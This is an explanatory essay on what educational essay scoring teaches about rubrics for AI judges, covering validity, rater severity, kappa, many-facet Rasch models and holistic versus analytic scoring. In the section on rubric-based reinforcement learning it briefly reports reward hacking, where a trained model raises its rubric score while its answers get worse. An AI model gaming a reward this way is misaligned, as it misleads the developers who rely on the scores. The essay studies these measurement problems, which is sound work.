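# What essay scoring in education teaches about rubrics for AI judges

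## What a rubric is meant to measure, in exams and in AI evaluation

A rubric is a written scoring guide that lists what to look for in a response and how to turn it into a score. Schools and testing companies have used rubrics for decades to mark work that has no answer key, especially essays. People did all the marking at first, but some of it later passed to automated essay scorers, programs that predict a human score from measurable features of the text. AI developers have since used rubrics for a similar problem. A program can check the answer to a sum, but it cannot check a chatbot's medical advice in the same way, so developers have a language model, called an AI judge, score the advice against a rubric.

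Each item in a rubric is a criterion, and the rater is the person or model that assigns the score. Educational researchers have long studied raters and their mistakes, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) complain in *Autorubric* that AI evaluation has yet to apply that work systematically. Applying it requires a few ideas from measurement theory, which are easiest to understand through examples.

### One essay and one chatbot answer

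The Texas Education Agency's *Texas SST Argumentative Writing Rubric* (2026) covers pupils from grade 6 to the first high-school English course. To earn 2 points for organisation and development of ideas, an essay needs a clearly identifiable claim, a consistent focus and a purposeful structure with an effective introduction and conclusion. From grade 8, it must also raise a counterargument and answer it.

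Suppose a grade 8 pupil writes to the school board that lessons should start at nine. The letter opens with its claim, stays on the subject, and ends properly, but it doesn't mention parents who leave for work at seven or any other objection. By the rubric's wording, it falls short of a 2, though a lenient rater might let its strengths make up for the omission. Other wording leaves more room for interpretation. The version for grades 3 to 5, the Texas Education Agency's *Texas SST Argumentative/Opinion Writing Rubric* (2026), describes good evidence as "specific and well chosen", and two careful teachers can disagree about whether a cousin's experience at another school is well chosen.

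Now suppose a user asks a chatbot how to remove a tick. The chatbot replies that one should grip the tick close to the skin with fine-tipped tweezers and pull straight up, and that if it won't let go, one should cover it with petroleum jelly and wait. The petroleum jelly is bad advice, since it leaves the tick attached for longer. A short rubric for this question, with the verdicts on this answer, might look like this:

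| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to grip the tick close to the skin and pull it straight out | +5 | Yes |
| Tells the user to see a doctor if a rash or fever follows | +3 | No |
| Recommends smothering or burning the tick | −4 | Yes |

The criteria about pulling and about the doctor are presence criteria, because an answer meets them by including something. The criterion about smothering is an absence criterion, because an answer meets it by leaving that advice out. The Texas rubric gives one score for several qualities, while this rubric gives a separate verdict on each.

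### Construct, reliability and validity

The Texas score is meant to show a school how well a pupil can argue in writing, and the tick score is meant to show a developer whether the chatbot gives sound medical advice. The quality a score is meant to measure is called the construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so every score is an inference from a piece of text.

Scores are reliable if another rater, or the same rater a week later, would give the same essay the same mark. They are valid if they support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the classic statement of the modern view, Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test itself. A high mark for the letter about school hours may be good evidence that the pupil can organise an argument but poor evidence that she knows anything about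 sleep.

Two raters can therefore agree and both be wrong. If both mistake length for depth, their marks will be similar, and a consistency check won't detect the error.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested AI judges for this failure. The construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only features such as wording, clause order or length, which should not affect a sound judge's verdict. Others were just as small but changed the claim itself, for instance from a method that may improve performance in one river basin to a method that improves it in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits made a real difference. The researchers compared seven judges at settings where they kept their verdicts on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless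 edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A test of consistency alone would have scored these judges highly. Judges may well do better on constructs less subtle than overclaiming.

Messick named two threats to validity. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. His example is a test of subject knowledge with heavy reading demands, on which a pupil who knows the subject but reads poorly scores too low. Scores can also be too high, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. Construct underrepresentation means that the test or rubric fails to cover important parts of the construct. The tick rubric has this fault, because a chatbot could add an invented statistic about Lyme disease or put six paragraphs of tick biology before the advice without changing its score.

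What counts as irrelevant is open to dispute. Messick noted that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers had made it part of the broader "mathematical power" they wanted to assess. Rubric writers have to settle such questions, partly by choosing weights. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics for AI agents with a panel's view of which criteria were essential. The panel consisted of five expert personas played by a language model. Ten of the rubrics gave more of the score to requirements the panel considered less essential. This shows a disagreement between human experts and a model's imitation of experts, and it is not obvious which side was right.

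### Why averaging removes only one kind of error

One can write any score as a sum:

score = intended quality + irrelevant influences + random error

Random error is error that would differ if the scoring were repeated, such as a tired examiner's slip or chance variation in a language model's output. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, its neat handwriting adds half a point with every reader, and each reading also has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of 100 independent readings would be near 4.5, with a random error of about 0.1, because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. More readings would reduce the random error further, but they would not remove the half point added by the handwriting.

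Classical test theory, the statistics behind many reliability figures, does not separate the intended quality from irrelevant influences that all raters share. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, gives the standard model, in which a score is a "true score" plus random error, and the true score is the average that a whole population of raters would give. If they all like neat handwriting, the true score includes the handwriting. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores:

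reliability = true-score variance ÷ (true-score variance + error variance ÷ number of raters)

When true-score and error variance are equal, one rater gives a reliability of 0.50, two give 0.67 and four give 0.80. The increase is the same whether the raters are measuring argument or penmanship.

Random error can account for much of the variation in an AI judge's scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 study of repeated scoring, two judges scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance was noise between repeats. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, which averaging all 50 scores would cut to less than 0.2. The study attributes the remaining 55.3% to differences in quality, which seems to overstate the role of quality, because a judge's consistent preference for long answers would also be counted in that share.

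Using several judges helps only with errors they do not share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested majority votes among judges of the same kind on two benchmarks. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the votes' actual accuracy by a median of 0.078 and 0.093, and accounting for shared errors reduced the misses to 0.008 and 0.004. Mixed panels can also share a bias. In the variance formula of *CyclicJudge* (2026), the term for judge bias falls to zero when every judge on the panel takes part. But the formula measures each judge's bias relative to the panel's average, so it leaves out any bias the whole panel shares.

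### What an AI judge does

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) print their judges' instructions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge receives the user's question, the answer and a numbered list of criteria. For each criterion, it writes an explanation and then a verdict of true or false. A criterion with several parts is met only if the answer meets every part, but if the criterion gives examples after a phrase like "such as", one of them is enough. For an undesirable criterion, the judge reports whether the fault is present, so "true" counts against the answer. For the tick answer, a correct judge returns true, false, true. Ordinary code then combines the verdicts with the weights.

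Rao and Callison-Burch's software sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so the verdicts do not influence one another, and lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. Many evaluations use no rubric score at all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes grading each answer on its own from preference evaluation, in which the judge compares answers and picks the better one.

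Developers use rubric scores to compare models. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges score three AI research assistants on 65 questions with a total of 931 criteria. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but their scores differed considerably. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with one judge and 0.771 with the other, and the gap between the top two systems was statistically significant with only one of the judges. If a judge does better than chance, errors that affect two models equally shrink the difference between their scores but don't change which one scores higher. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that errors that affect the models unequally can reverse their order, and that adding more tasks does not fix this.

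Developers also use the scores to train models, which is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question (16 in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues), the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Anything that affects the score, including irrelevant influences, therefore also affects the model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the rubric score can rise while the answers get worse overall.

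### The rubric score as a reward

Their formula for the reward R is

R = [ Σ w × g (positive weights) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (negative weights) ] ÷ Σ |w| (all weights)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, |w| is that weight without its sign, and g is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The result lies between 0 and 1. For the tick answer, the numerator is 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 4 × (1 − 1) = 5 and the denominator is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, so the reward is 0.42. Without the petroleum jelly, the answer would be harmless and get 9/12, or 0.75. With both the petroleum jelly and the sentence about the doctor, it would get 8/12, or 0.67, which is most of the way to the harmless answer's score.

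A blank reply earns 4/12, or 0.33, because it does not recommend smothering. Rao and Callison-Burch's formula treats negative weights as deductions. It adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, divides by the total of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The blank reply then gets 0 and the original answer gets (5 − 4)/8, or 0.13. For a single question, the two formulas rank answers in the same order, except when this limit creates a tie. For example, a reply that recommends only petroleum jelly ties with the blank one under the deduction formula but scores lower than it under the other. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable, even when the judge's verdicts are identical.

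### What agreement statistics hide

Researchers usually check a new rater, human or machine, by comparing its scores with those of human raters. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of responses on which the two scores are identical.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 for scores perfectly in step and 0 for no linear relation. It does not show whether one set is higher than the other. A rater who gives every essay exactly one point less than a colleague has a correlation of 1 with that colleague, but fails more pupils. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly too lenient when it checked short science answers against lists of ten points. Its totals had a correlation of 0.921 with the correct ones, but it credited 10.4% of the points that were absent and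 rejected only 0.1% of those present, which raised the average score by about half a point.

Quadratically weighted kappa is the usual statistic in research on essay scoring. It compares how much two raters disagree with how much they would disagree if each kept the same set of scores but assigned them to essays at random. It squares the differences, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Testing programmes generally accept values above 0.70 and regard values above 0.80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026).

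*Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) gives a small example of how kappa behaves. One rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 1 and 3. The squared differences average 0.67. The average expected by chance, found by pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other, is 1.33, so kappa is 1 − 0.67/1.33 = 0.50. If both raters instead give the third essay a 4, they disagree by the same amount, but the chance average rises to 3.11 and kappa rises to just under 0.79. The same thing happens with real essays. On one essay task, a scoring program trained on the mean of two human scores reached a kappa of 0.675, and the same kind of program trained on their sum reached 0.702, enough to cross the usual threshold even though the human scores were the same.

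Unlike correlation, kappa falls when one rater is harsher. An approximation that Uto uses gives a kappa of about 0.67 for the rater who marks everything one point down, if scores have a standard deviation of 1. Kappa alone does not show whether the drop came from severity, a narrower spread of scores or a different ranking of the essays. For that reason, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also reports the mean signed error, which is the average of the judge's score minus the human score. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) show in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that kappa can also mislead when the dataset is small or most essays share the same few scores.

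Reliability coefficients similarly depend on the answers being judged. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. A standard coefficient of internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

A program can agree with the average of two human scores more closely than the two humans agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than either of them, because the average contains less random error than either score alone. In one of Uto's simulations with noisy raters, two raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.683, while a program exactly as error-prone as one of them would have reached about 0.749 against their average.

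All of these checks take the reference scores as given. Chen and colleagues built predictors that compared two chatbot answers using only their surface form, with no information about whether either was right. On MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, one such predictor matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with about half for guessing. An AI judge could therefore agree with those voters well above chance using only surface form.

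## One overall score, separate scores or a list of points

In 1959 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students without giving the readers any standards. The readers included English teachers, natural scientists, lawyers and business executives. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) reported in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* that 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. At that level of agreement, a testing programme would need to average the grades of about nine readers per paper to reach a reliability of 0.80. The researchers chose a mixed group and gave it no instructions in order to expose disagreements, so these figures show how much readers differ when marking is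 least controlled.

More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the tastes of individual readers. To explain the rest, the researchers used factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found five "schools of thought". From the readers' comments, they identified the qualities these schools valued: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording (Haswell and Elliot, 2019, *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*). A reader who cares most about ideas and one who cares most about mechanics will grade a thoughtful, badly spelt paper very differently. But the five factors were themselves correlated, and a single general factor accounted for those correlations, so the readers did share some sense of which papers were good.

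The study therefore supported two opposite remedies. If readers share a sense of overall merit, an examiner can ask each of them for a single overall score and average the scores, which is holistic scoring. If they disagree because they weigh the qualities differently, the examiner can set the weights in advance and have them score each quality separately, which is analytic scoring. A points-based mark scheme goes further and replaces most judgement of quality with a list of things to find.

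### The same answer scored three ways

Suppose a science test asks why washing dries faster on a windy day, and a pupil writes: "The water turns into vapour and goes into the air. Wind blows the damp air away from the clothes and brings drier air, so more water can leave. Wind is also warmer than still air." The last sentence is false.

A holistic rater reads the answer once and gives it a single score, say from 0 to 4. She might give a 3 to a good explanation that contains a mistake. A colleague who considers the mistake more serious might give it a 2, and the scores alone wouldn't show why the raters disagreed.

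An analytic rater might give separate scores out of 4 for accuracy, explanation and clarity. The mistake lowers accuracy to 2. Explanation gets 3 because the pupil doesn't fully explain why damp air matters, and clarity gets 4. The total is 9 out of 12.

A points-based mark scheme might offer one mark for each of these points:

- water evaporates from the cloth
- the air next to the cloth becomes damp
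- damp air slows evaporation
- wind replaces the damp air with drier air

The pupil makes the first, second and fourth points and gets 3 out of 4, though a generous marker might accept "so more water can leave" as the third point. The false sentence doesn't lower the score, because no item on the list concerns it.

Now suppose the pupil can make one change, either deleting the false sentence or adding that damp air slows evaporation. One rater's scores might be:

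| Version of the answer | Holistic (out of 4) | Analytic (out of 12) | Points (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| False sentence deleted | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Missing point added, false sentence kept | 3 | 10 | 4 |

Deleting the mistake is the better change under holistic and analytic scoring, but adding the point is better under the mark scheme. The choice of format can therefore reverse the ranking of two answers even if the rater reads both correctly.

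### How holistic scoring became standard

Holistic scoring began in British school examinations. In 1940 R. K. Robertson, the chief examiner for Devon, had four teachers read each of about 2,500 essays by children seeking places in secondary schools. The teachers read quickly and scored each essay on a 13-point scale, and Robertson averaged their scores. Stephen Wiseman, who later held the same post, published an account of the system in 1949 and found it better than analytic marking, which scores separate criteria. Haswell and Elliot quote his complaint that after analytic marking the obvious best essay "is not at the top of the list". Wiseman still preferred analytic marking for teaching, because it shows pupils what to work on.

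In the United States, multiple-choice tests had largely replaced essays in college admissions, partly because readers disagreed so much. In 1966, Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman of ETS argued for bringing essays back. Each pupil in their study wrote five essays, and five readers gave each essay a quick overall score on a three-point scale. The combined scores were reliable and added information that the multiple-choice sections lacked, but they required 25 readings per pupil.

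Large programmes came to rely on training readers instead of having each essay read so many times. In Haswell and Elliot's description of the method, readers learn the standard from a scoring guide and anchor responses, two of them score each essay independently, and a senior reader may step in if their scores are too far apart. The College Board, which owns the SAT admissions test, helped spread the method through its Advanced Placement examinations. ASCD's *A Guide to Standardized Writing Assessment* dates the rise of holistic scoring to the 1970s, when large timed writing tests arrived, and describes it as still dominant in major tests. The usual form today is "modified" holistic scoring, in which the reader gives one score but can consult a written description of each score level.

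### Do separate scores make raters agree?

The early comparisons conflict, and most of them varied something besides the format. In a British study from the 1930s, ten teachers scored 75 essays by impression and a matched set of 75 on six weighted criteria, from ideas to handwriting. The analytic scores were more lenient and less spread out. B. M. D. Cast then had 12 teachers mark 40 compositions by whichever method they normally used, and found that analytic marking separated the candidates slightly better. At ETS in 1950, Ann Coward compared the two formats on a Foreign Service examination, but she told only the holistic readers to use the whole ten-point scale and to give scores near the middle most often. Haswell and Elliot think this instruction may explain how closely the two sets of scores correlated.

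Fixing the weights did not end the disagreement either. In 1960 C. C. Anderson had three markers score 440 essays by 55 students on Diederich's scale, which had set weights for thought, style and sentence structure. The markers' scores diverged for 78% of the students. In addition, 71% of the students wrote noticeably better on some occasions than on others, which no scoring format can correct.

Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, ran a small randomised experiment with 24 Swedish teachers. All of them graded the same four pupils, aged 12, on four pieces of writing in English. Thirteen teachers graded each piece as it arrived during the term and then chose an overall grade for each pupil. The other 11 saw all the writing at once and gave only the overall grade. The two groups compare as follows:

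| Agreement between pairs of teachers | Graded piece by piece | Graded all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Same overall grade | 66% | 46% |
| Within one grade | 94% | 90% |
| Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Although the researchers call the first method analytic, it gives each of the pupil's assignments a single grade. The experiment therefore supports breaking a large judgement into smaller ones, but it doesn't test whether separate scores for ideas and grammar would help. The evidence is also weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because each teacher appears in many pairs.

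In their written reasons, both groups of teachers mentioned much the same strengths and weaknesses, and they put the pupils in nearly the same order. They disagreed about which grade these strengths and weaknesses added up to, perhaps because they weighted the criteria differently. *Analytic or holistic* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021), a follow-up with 74 teachers, again found more agreement with piece-by-piece grading, though the difference was statistically significant only in English, not mathematics. This time, teachers who graded all the work at once referred to criteria more often in their reasons, while those who graded piece by piece often cited a grade level without saying what had earned it. The piece-by-piece graders may have reached agreement partly by averaging their earlier grades instead of reconsidering the work.

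Raters can still disagree when they use a written rubric, whatever its format. According to Jönsson and Balan, Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of rubric research found that most of the assessments fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. A later review by Brookhart and Chen was more positive about reliability, provided that the criteria are clear and focused and the raters are adequately trained.

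### Can criteria written in advance capture quality?

Royce Sadler, an Australian specialist in assessment, turned Wiseman's complaint into a general argument in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009). An experienced marker can judge a piece of work outstanding as a whole but find that it scores only moderately on the criteria, or the reverse. Sadler argued that this happens partly because any list selects from the many qualities that could matter, some of which become relevant only when a particular piece of work displays them. The criteria also overlap, so the sum of their scores may not match the quality of the whole. For example, a pupil might explain drying by comparing damp air to a crowded doorway that the wind keeps clearing. A marker looking for "damp air slows evaporation" might miss that the pupil understands, which a good teacher would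 see.

Linda Mabry argued in *Writing to the Rubric* (1999) that rubrics which make scoring uniform also make writing uniform, because teachers teach what the rubric rewards and pupils produce it. An essay can then meet every criterion and still lack substance.

Panadero and Jonsson replied to the critics in *A Critical Review of the Arguments Against the Use of Rubrics* (2020). They accepted some concerns but found that much of the criticism rested on anecdote and personal experience. They also thought many critics saw rubrics too narrowly, as scoring sheets for tests, when teachers also use them to show students what good work looks like.

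This reply weakens Mabry's argument more than Sadler's. Whether rubrics make pupils' writing duller is an empirical question that anecdotes can't settle. Sadler's point, that a finite list will miss some of what makes work good, would hold even if rubrics helped every class that used them. How much it matters in practice depends on how free the rater is to depart from the list. A teacher who notices the crowded doorway can give credit for it even if it isn't on the list.

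### Checklists for AI judges

An AI judge usually has less freedom than that teacher because developers tend to give it something close to a points-based mark scheme. A classic analytic rubric has a few broad criteria, such as organisation or style, that apply to every essay, and the rater scores the essay on a scale for each. AI evaluations often have a separate list of yes-or-no items for every question, as in the tick example.

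A test by Rao and Callison-Burch on a college chemistry examination shows how close the resemblance is. People had checked 1,240 student answers to four questions against 27 yes-or-no criteria. The criteria had no weights, so the researchers estimated them from the marks teaching assistants had given. For three of the four questions, the estimated weights were close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks, so the assistants had in effect been adding up points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged a held-out set of answers and matched the human verdicts on 78.0% of 819 decisions, or 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. In earlier work on the same data, a much smaller model trained for the task had reached 86.8%.

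Yes-or-no criteria are attractive partly because a judge can match the expected verdict exactly more often. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash assess 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, its yes-or-no verdict on factual accuracy matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness, exact matches ranged from 38% to 58%, although 85% to 93% of scores were within one step of the reference. Some of that difference arises because a rater with two options is more likely to pick the right one by chance than a rater with five. Agreement measured by kappa was higher for naturalness (0.72) than for factual accuracy (0.64), but the two figures come from different versions of kappa and aren't strictly comparable.

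The mark-scheme format also brings the weaknesses of adding up points. On the washing question, a pupil could describe evaporation and damp air perfectly, never mention wind, and still get three marks out of four without having answered the question. Aich and colleagues propose a measure of this weakness called failure score retention. It is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If all the weights are positive, it is

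failure score retention = 1 − (smallest weight of an essential criterion ÷ sum of all weights)

An answer that misses one of four equal marks scores 0.75, while one that misses one of twenty scores 0.95. Longer checklists therefore tend to reduce the penalty for an essential failure, unless the rubric writer gives that criterion much more weight or adds a rule that caps the score. A holistic rater can fail an answer that misses the point without such a rule.

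Human markers can also soften the effects of a bad list. In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, Moons and Vandervieren say that a main source of disagreement in marking mathematics is conflict between the total from the mark scheme and the assessor's own view of the answer. Some assessors may then adjust the marks to get the total they think fair. Moons and Vandervieren have assessors tick ready-made feedback items, and compare those who can see the resulting grade with those who can't. Like the second group, an AI judge that receives one criterion per call can't see the grade. Developers separate the calls partly to prevent the halo effect, in which one impression influences every score. The separation also means that nobody looks at the total and objects when an answer that leaves out the wind gets three out of four.

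The developer then has to find the flaws in the list before using it, and a language model may not be much help. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, such as deleting or merging criteria. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect, if any, in damaged and undamaged versions. It answered correctly 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

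### Holistic and analytic scoring by AI judges

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compares five open-weight models with human raters on three collections of essays. The first has 24,728 essays by American pupils, each with a single score from 1 to 6. The other two contain essays by learners of English. One has 6,482 essays with scores for six traits, including cohesion and grammar, and the other has 8,487 with scores for content, organisation and language. Each model scored the essays once with a short prompt that named only the traits and the scale, and once with the full rubric text.

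The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reached a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.60 on the single holistic scores, while its best averages on the two analytic collections were 0.32 and 0.41. The scoring format alone may not explain this gap, because the collections also differ in their writers, tasks and scales. Agreement also varied by trait. With the short prompt, the model's kappa for cohesion was 0.57, slightly above the 0.53 it achieved on the single scores with the same kind of prompt, but its kappa for grammar was only 0.20.

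Most of the difference in kappa between cohesion and grammar comes from the model's harshness. On a five-point scale, it scored grammar 1.04 points lower than the human raters did, and cohesion only 0.12 points lower. A rough estimate from the published averages and spreads is that subtracting the average offset from every score would raise kappa for grammar from 0.20 to about 0.49 and barely change it for cohesion. The model was therefore much better at telling strong grammar from weak than its original kappa suggests.

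Human raters may have made allowances for people learning English, while the prompts didn't tell the model the writers' age, level or first language. Whatever the cause, a school could detect the offset with very little marking. Five essays were enough to show that the model marked grammar too harshly, but cohesion took 70 to 85. The researchers recommend marking a small sample by hand and correcting the model's scores by the average difference.

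The full rubric text had opposite effects in the two formats. It raised the best model's kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 and its exact agreement from 17% to 47% on the single scores, but lowered the average kappa from 0.32 to 0.24 on the six-trait essays. The researchers suspect that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. Their prompts listed the traits together, so a separate prompt for each trait might avoid the problem. The pattern had exceptions among the weaker models, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025.

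### Which list should the judge check?

A judge can also break an answer into small parts without a ready-made rubric, as long as it has a reference answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared this approach with holistic judging. The judge decided whether a reference answer supported a candidate answer fully, partially or not at all, and an answer that left out reference content counted as only partially supported. In the holistic version, the judge weighed correctness and completeness together. In another version, it listed the claims in the candidate answer and checked each against the reference. In a third, it listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the candidate covered them, which amounts to writing a points-based mark scheme on the spot.

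On 200 ambiguous questions that need several answers, each with one complete and one incomplete candidate, the choice of list made a large difference:

| Judge | Holistic | Lists the candidate's claims | Lists the reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

A list of the candidate's claims can't contain what the candidate left out. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it worked from such a list, and 87% when it listed the reference's claims. Listing claims used 28% to 29% more tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) than holistic judging. The holistic prompt mentioned completeness but the original candidate-list prompt didn't, which could have biased the comparison. Zhang then added completeness to the candidate-list prompt, and the gap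 remained on a smaller sample.

The result was different for questions that invite common misconceptions, where the bad answers contradicted the reference instead of omitting part of it. On these questions, checking the candidate's claims was more accurate than holistic judging for all four judges tested, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Listing both the reference's and the candidate's claims in one call was less accurate on the ambiguous questions than listing the reference's claims alone, and it cost more.

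These scores all depend on Zhang's decision to count an omission as a fault. Zhang was more forgiving when labelling 60 of the answers by hand. One candidate gave only the date on which the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage through Congress. Zhang labelled this answer "supported" because what it did say was correct. Under the hand labels, the order reversed for every judge. Listing the candidate's claims did best and listing the reference's claims did worst, though only three or four answers separated them. In a further test on 100 answers written by Claude models, judges that listed the reference's claims accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as complete. Some of the rejected answers probably did leave out something important, but others may have omitted only details that the person asking didn't need.

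## Severe and lenient raters, and scores that bunch together

A rubric can define what raters look for without defining how much of it is enough. Two teachers may agree that a criterion is about accurate grammar, but one forgives four mistakes on a page and the other forgives none. Severity is a rater's consistent tendency to score lower than other raters, and leniency is the opposite. Central tendency is a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

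Here is how such habits might look in five essays scored from 1 to 6:

| Essay | Typical rater | Severe rater | Rater with central tendency | Rater who favours the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The severe rater puts the essays in the right order but fails essay C if the pass mark is 4. The rater with central tendency gives the right average score and passes the right essays, but gives the two best essays the same score and the two worst the same score. All three unusual raters correlate with the typical one at about 0.95 or higher, so correlation would barely reveal any of these habits.

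A rater can show more than one of these effects. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) places raters on two separate scales, one from harshness to leniency and the other from "centrality", or bunching scores near the middle, to "extremism". Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, add randomness, the halo effect and differential severity, in which a rater is harsher in some cases than in others.

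### A model that separates the rater from the essay

In a real examination, raters usually mark different essays. A low average may then mean a harsh rater or a weak batch. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the essays and the severity of the raters together. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the German testing researcher Thomas Eckes, gives this version for essays scored on several criteria:

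ln [ P(score k) ÷ P(score k − 1) ] = θ − β − α − τₖ

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that the essay gets a score of k rather than k − 1. On the right, θ is the writer's proficiency, β is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. All are measured in logits. Adding one logit to the right side multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and subtracting one divides them by the same number.

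Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4, the three steps have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and the writer's proficiency exactly equals the difficulty of the criterion, so that θ − β = 0. A judge of average severity has an α of 0. For the step from 2 to 3, the right side is then 0, which means even odds. If the essay gets one of those two scores, it has a 50% chance of the 3. For a judge one logit more severe, the right side is −1, the odds fall to 0.37 to 1, and the chance falls to 0.37/1.37, or 27%. Doing the same for every step gives the chance of each score:

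| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| One logit more severe | 21% | 57% | 21% | 1% | 22% |

The expected score for the same essay drops from 2.5 to about 2.0. The extra severity has less effect on an essay far from a boundary between scores. If the average judge would choose the higher of two neighbouring scores 95% of the time, the severe judge would still choose it 87% of the time.

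To estimate these quantities, a program searches for the values that best account for all the scores. It needs enough essays marked by more than one rater to link every rater to the others. The adjustment matters because some raters receive weaker essays than others. Two raters in the guide's data had nearly identical averages, 3.48 and 3.49 on a scale from 2 to 5, because the more lenient one had received weaker essays. The model estimated that on equally good essays they would have averaged 3.94 and 3.64.

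The model measures severity relative to the raters' average, which it usually sets to zero, so it cannot detect when all the raters are too lenient. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out that the basic version also treats all raters as equally consistent and each rater's severity as constant, and they propose a version that lets both vary. The basic equation has no term for central tendency, so analysts look for it indirectly, for example by checking whether scores vary less than the model predicts.

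### How much trained examiners differ

Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, used the model on a German test for foreign applicants to German universities. In April 2002, 29 raters scored essays by 1,359 candidates. The raters were experienced teachers who had been trained and strictly selected. Two of them independently scored each essay on three criteria, each with four levels.

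The most lenient and most severe raters were 4.26 logits apart, about a third of the spread among the candidates. If an average rater were equally likely to put an essay on either side of a boundary between two levels, then by the model's equation the most severe rater would choose the higher level about 10% of the time, and the most lenient about 89%.

These differences changed some candidates' levels. One candidate's essay went to the most severe rater and another who was harsher than average. Its average of 4.33 earned the second-highest level, but adjusting for severity raised the score to 4.65, enough for the highest. Two lenient raters gave another candidate an average of 4.50, which earned the highest level, but the adjustment lowered it to 4.03. Adjusting all the scores would have moved 183 candidates (13.5%) to a different level on the writing test, 140 of them down and 43 up. On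 the speaking test, it would have moved 17.1%.

Each rater was fairly consistent, so a single severity number describes each one reasonably well. But in 38% of rater-criterion pairings, the scores differed substantially from what the rater's overall severity predicted. For example, a rater could be strict about language and lenient about content. For about a quarter of the raters, scores varied less than the model predicted. Eckes notes that this could be central tendency or a halo effect, and the statistic can't distinguish between the two.

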